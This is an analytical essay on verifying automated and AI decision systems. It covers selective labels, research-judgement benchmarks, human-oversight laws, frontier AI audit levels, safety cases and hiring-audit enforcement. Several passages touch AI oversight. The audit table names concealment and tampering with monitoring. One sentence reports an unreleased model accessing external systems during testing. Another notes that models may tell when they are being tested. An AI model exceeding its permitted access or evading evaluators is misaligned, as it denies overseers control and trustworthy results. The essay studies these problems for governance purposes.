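Some decisions determine whether anyone ever learns the right answer. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Similarly, a court can't find out whether the defendants it detained would have returned for trial. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*. Green and Chen's experiment with online workers had the same limit, because it could score predictions only for defendants a court had released.

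Suppose a bank's software assesses 10,000 applicants and approves 6,000, of whom 300 default. The bank might report that the software was right in 95 percent of cases, but that figure covers only the approved applicants. If all 4,000 refused applicants would have repaid, the software was wrong about 4,300 applicants, and if none would have, it was wrong about 300. The error rate over all applicants is therefore between 3 and 43 percent, and more years of the same data would not narrow that range.

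The bank could narrow it by lending to a random 200 of the people its software would refuse. If 140 of them repay, about 70 percent of the refusals were probably wrong. The other 60 would be bad loans, which the bank could afford if the loans were small. A court can hardly release a random sample of defendants it believes are dangerous, but researchers can learn something by comparing how lenient and strict judges treat similar defendants.

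A benefits office can check its refusals more easily than a bank can, because whether a claimant's income was above the ceiling is a fact about the past. An official can reopen any refused file and work out the answer. The office loses this advantage if it counts only successful appeals as errors. If the software wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 200 of them appeal and win, the office will record 200 errors. It will record none of the wrongful payments, because the people who receive them don't appeal.

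### When the graders disagree

Tasks that no later result will settle, such as judging whether a plan is worth pursuing, are at the hard end of the ranking. Good results on checkable tasks are a poor guide to performance on these. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capabilities.

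In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In the test, a model has to say which of two proposals a researcher preferred.

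The main difficulty was getting usable answers from the humans. At first, researchers agreed with one another's preferences 53 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was 49 percent afterwards. Agreement reached 68 percent only on the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher had revised their judgement after discussion and felt strongly confident about it. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs at 77 percent.

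The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences in 60 percent of pairs, and the weakest in about 41 percent. With only 92 pairs, each figure is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Either a consistent bias or bad luck could explain a score as low as 41 percent. Baig and colleagues did find a bias. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

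These results don't show that the models have worse judgement than the researchers, because the score measures agreement, not whether a proposal would lead to good research. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussion. When *TASTE* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter doubted that this kind of set-up gave either side enough resources for a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues traced 17 percent of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, which more time would fix. More careful reading won't settle the 23 percent that came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, or the 21 percent that came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty.

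Disagreement among graders also limits how accurate a test can show a system to be. Suppose one proposal in each pair is in fact better, and two researchers each identify it independently with the same probability *q*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is *q*² + (1 − *q*)². For this to be 77 percent, *q* must be about 87 percent. A perfect judge would then score only 87 percent, because the other 13 percent of the labels are wrong. If a rule required 95 percent accuracy on such a test, perfect judges would fail and systems that had learned the graders' mistakes could pass.

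Researchers have tried other sources of right answers. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, with the reviewers' soundness scores as the right answers, so the standard is again set by graders. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that the same research communities went on to publish. The models fell well short, but a proposal unlike anything the community published may be either bad or ahead of its time.

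Using results is better where they exist. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) examined points in long tasks where an AI agent could go in two directions, and used the recorded outcome to decide which was better. After a model learned from these cases, its advice raised another agent's success rate from 14.6 to 33.7 percent. This method in effect moves a question of judgement up the ranking, to the tasks where ground truth arrives later. It also avoids relying on first impressions, which can be unreliable: earlier work found that judgements of research ideas often flip once somebody carries the ideas out. The method is less useful for research on the risks of future AI systems, where the outcome may arrive too late to help.

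A benefits office that wanted to automate hardship waivers could have three officials separately decide 1,000 old cases. If all three agreed on 600, those would be a reasonable test of how the software handles clear cases. On the other 400, a high score would show only that the software imitates one official rather than another, and these are the cases where discretion under the statute matters most.

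Some defects can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, which is a flaw whichever proposal is better. Similarly, a tester could change only the nationality in 500 waiver requests and see whether any decision changes. If none does, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.6 percent on the share of decisions that depend on the stated nationality. The tester would not need to know which families deserved the waiver to check that the office obeys a ban on discrimination.

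## Audits and assurance in place of human review

An office that tests its own software can pick easy cases. The software's supplier has even more reason to pick them, and the EU's AI Act lets most suppliers assess their own products. Several proposals would instead have an institution check the system as a whole, so that officials review individual cases only where somebody has shown that their review helps.

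### Justifying a system before anyone uses it

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green argues roughly as follows:

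1. These policies let governments use doubtful algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. Most evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably, because they follow wrong recommendations and override right ones.
3. The condition therefore makes an algorithm look safe without making it safe, and shifts the blame from agency heads and suppliers to front-line staff.

One of Green's examples is Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation and said the technology had not failed, although by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

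The second premise is a little too strong. The clinicians who read knee scans caught about two thirds of the AI's errors and rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one. But Green's proposal depends only on the weaker claim that nobody should assume oversight works before testing it.

Green's proposal would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. It would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the software is. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous, open tests.

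| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is not trustworthy | Humans decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
| Algorithm is trustworthy | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | Humans decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Green therefore accepts almost complete substitution for a decision like applying an income ceiling, but not for a hardship waiver. Wherever people and software work together, Green would require the agency to show by experiment that the combination improves decisions. The agency would first test lay people, who are quick to recruit, and then the officials who will use the system. After adoption, it would track overrides. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before it could use the algorithm. One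 model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

This makes the council, rather than the official, the accountable decider, because its members answer to voters for adopting the system. That is close to the democratic authorisation Stone and Mittelstadt want. But the office has to justify the software, while nobody has to show that officials decide well, because humans decide by default. Suppose officials get 5 percent of 100,000 claims a year wrong, and the office takes two years to justify software that gets 2 percent wrong. The delay results in 6,000 additional wrong decisions. An agency should probably have to measure its officials' error rate alongside the software's.

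The agency also writes its own justification. The Robodebt proposal that Cabinet approved didn't mention income averaging, and an agency could mislead a city council in the same way. The council needs somebody outside the agency to check the report.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for such outside checks. It proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to verify the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most capable AI models. The auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm there before its release, and because the model they test may differ from the one customers use. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they would gain from more auditing but also know its practical obstacles.

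The plan distinguishes four *AI Assurance Levels*, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks; queries to the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
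| 2, moderate | Months; logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; the models' internals and any record or meeting | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

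Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought the top two levels were not yet feasible, but that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 if investment began soon.

So the audits that companies can buy today mostly rely on the company being honest. The Commonwealth Ombudsman similarly relied on officials' honesty when reviewing Robodebt, and they misled the Ombudsman about the law. An audit at level 1 or 2 protects well against carelessness, which is probably more common than fraud, but it won't do much to reassure people who distrust the company.

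Audit results also go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each certificate state the model version and safeguards it covers, and lapse when these change materially. There is not yet agreement on how large a change must be to count as material.

A benefits office would learn from such an audit that the developer guards the model against theft and tests whether it can help with cyberattacks, but not whether the model reads payslips correctly. Somebody would still have to audit the office's own use of the model.

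### Who accepts a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long used them for hazardous systems. The benefits office's safety case for refusing claims automatically might make three claims:

- The software wrongly refuses fewer than 1 percent of entitled claimants. The evidence is a random sample that officials worked out from the statute.
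- Staff would notice a widespread fault within a week. The evidence is a drill in which a tester planted errors.
- Anyone wrongly refused gets the money within ten days of complaining. The evidence is the record of past complaints.

A critic can then attack each claim separately. If the drill took place in a quiet month, for example, the second claim is weak. This makes a safety case more useful than a general assurance that an official oversees the system. But whoever writes a safety case wants it to succeed, and may leave out the claim that would fail. A safety case for Robodebt could have left out the claim that averaging was lawful.

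OpenAI has adopted safety cases for its own models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it also required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The change followed an incident in which an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing. In August the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and said its safety rules were outdated, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

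Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If a similar arrangement governs the safety cases, the company judges whether its own argument is good enough. The August pause suggests that internal control can restrain a company even when this seriously hurts the company. But outsiders have to trust that it will do so again when a competitor is about to release a better model. Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, auditors would verify most or all of a safety case at level 2, and every material part of it at level 3.

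### Verifiers that developers may hire

Outsiders also need a way to tell good auditors from bad ones. California took a first step on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. The first (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates *independent verification organisations*, auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing the risks of AI. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. The second law, AB 1405, requires a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports.

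California's SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire a verifier, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that developers in general must be audited. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires yearly independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

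An earlier version of the Californian bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers a stronger reason to hire a verifier. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim could show otherwise. The certificate would have replaced part of the developer's duty to answer for harm. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a lawsuit but not conclusive. That is better for victims, especially while nobody knows how good the verifiers are, but developers gain less from an audit.

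Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Competition could make audits cheaper and better, but also more lenient, since the developer chooses and pays the verifier. SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the result, but a verifier who fails a client's model may still lose next year's contract. SB 813 also largely lacks the accountability for outcomes that Freedman wants. In its procedures, the agency must consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and doubts about a verifier's competence, but the law doesn't specifically list harm caused by a model that the verifier had passed.

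### Federal evaluators

The US Congress is considering a larger role for government. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), none of the three major proposals had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, announced in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would have required independent audits of large frontier developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The Foundation for American Innovation noted that it would also have overridden new state laws on such audits. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would leave stronger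 state laws in place, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, an auditor can mainly check whether a company keeps its own promises.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This is a full decider requirement, but it applies to the model and not to each of its actions. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

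Any approval requirement depends on how many evaluators the government has. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about another proposal, and adds that with only about five frontier companies, government assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones. That workload seems manageable. If five companies each released a model every two months and each evaluation took a team six weeks, the government would need about four teams. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate for level 1, the evaluations would cost $9 million to $18 million a year. With 50 companies, the government would need about 35 teams, and private auditors would make more sense.

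### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an *automated employment decision tool* unless someone has audited it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses the law as a case study.

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the rate at which the tool selects people of one race or gender, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool recommends 200 of 1,000 men and 140 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20 and 14 percent, so the ratio for women is 0.7. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that Local Law 144 does not require employers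 to do anything about a disparity that an audit finds. Under this law, the employer may publish the 0.7 ratio and keep using the tool.

The ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good candidates, and a tool that chose at random would score close to 1. The rules also leave open whether the auditor examines only the tool or the whole hiring process. This matters because in the European experiment on hiring and lending, professionals who saw recommendations from a fair AI still made decisions biased by nationality.

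Few employers published anything, and researchers found only 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, student investigators searched employers' websites for audits and notices, as a job seeker would. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices among 267 employers. The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, or may have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool, and an outsider can't tell which.

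Employers make that judgement themselves, and they can easily avoid the law. It applies only if the tool plays a predominant role in the decision, so they can give that role to human managers instead, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*. Making a human the decider, perhaps one who nearly always follows the software, thus removes the requirement on the output. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar incentive in a since-withdrawn EU proposal on AI liability, which excluded systems in which a human played a role.

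Most of the published audits showed ratios above the federal warning level. The researchers suspected that employers posted favourable audits and withheld unfavourable ones, since publishing a disparity could attract a lawsuit and lawyers might advise that ignoring the law was less risky. If so, the published results don't reliably show how biased hiring tools are.

The state's elected Comptroller then examined how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's summary, reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem. State auditors reviewed the same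 companies and found at least 17 potential problems that the department had missed. The summary adds that the department had received two complaints in two years, and that only three of investigators' 12 test calls to the city's helpline reached the right place.

The department also had trouble spotting violations by employers who disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Candidates were unlikely to report these violations, because someone who doesn't know that software rejected them has no reason to complain. The department accepted most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

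New York's record is evidence against a particular kind of audit law, in which companies decide whether the law covers them, a bad result has no consequences, and the enforcer waits for complaints. Such rules would not make hospitals or railways safe either. But using California's verifiers will also be voluntary, so the first two weaknesses could easily recur there.

### The auditor as a decider

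An audit is itself a decision that somebody has to make. A rule that replaces an official with an audited error rate therefore needs further rules about the auditor, much like those for the official.

The auditor must be independent. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) draws on research into financial auditing, where audit quality falls when companies select and pay their auditors or when auditors hope to sell them other services. The hiring company Pymetrics helped to frame the questions for its own audit. Financial rules often treat an auditor's independence as threatened if one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An auditor who worked only for five frontier companies would earn an average of 20 percent of its fees from each, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. At level 3, they would not let the audited company pay the auditor at all.

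Competence conflicts with independence, because many of the people who understand frontier models hold shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar these shareholders from leading audits of those companies but let them contribute if they disclose their holdings. An audit firm can also hire specialists, as the EU's Digital Services Act allows, but *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warns that lead auditors in finance already find it hard to supervise work they delegate. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that all oversight presupposes an overseer who can evaluate the system. It is doubtful that auditors can do so when a model is more capable than they are and can tell that they are testing it.

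Auditors also need access, but *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that they often struggle to get data and that people disagree about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Finally, auditors need to face consequences for bad audits. Brundage and colleagues mention evidence from finance that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings personally. Under such a rule, the auditor would sign in place of the official, even though testing the software was supposed to make a personal signature unnecessary.

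Somebody must also check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The chain of oversight would therefore end with elected politicians, as the German chain of appointments does. If nobody at the top can be removed, adding another auditor only creates another body that needs checking.

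### When one auditor can cover many decisions

Supporters of audits can reply that the question of who decides takes much less labor to settle for audits than for individual claims. Five officials who together review 100,000 claims a year, at five minutes per claim, work about 8,300 hours. An auditor who spends 20 minutes on each of 1,000 claims needs about 330 hours, or 4 percent as many. A second auditor who rechecks 50 of those claims for an hour each adds only 50 hours. Because each level makes fewer decisions than the one below it, the office can give the people who make them more time, better training and stricter independence. The Comptroller's team showed that the city's reviews were unreliable by examining only 32 companies.

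This works best when one version of the software applies one rule to every claim. If the supplier replaces the model every month and the auditor has to start again each time, the audits take about 4,000 hours a year, nearly half the time needed to sign everything. The saving also depends on the claims having right answers. An auditor who marked hardship waivers as right or wrong would be replacing the officials' discretion with their own, and would need the same authority as the officials.

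The auditor's findings must also have consequences. Rost rates the US medical device regulator as strong on accountability because it can recall a product or withdraw its authorisation. These are one author's ratings, but the contrast with Local Law 144 is clear enough. For the benefits office, parliament would have to let the auditor suspend the software, or oblige a named official to respond within a fixed time. Even then, an auditor who finds that 2 percent of decisions are wrong has not identified most of the 2,000 people affected. The people affected still need an official who can reopen their cases.

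Relying on one auditor also concentrates the risk of a bad one. Suppose one checker in ten is careless. Among 200 officials, about 20 will be careless, and roughly a tenth of claims will get no proper check. With a single auditor, the average is the same, but there is a 10 percent chance that no claim gets a proper check. A second auditor would cut that chance to 1 percent, provided the two don't share blind spots. Two auditors who relied on the department's own documents would probably both have passed Robodebt.
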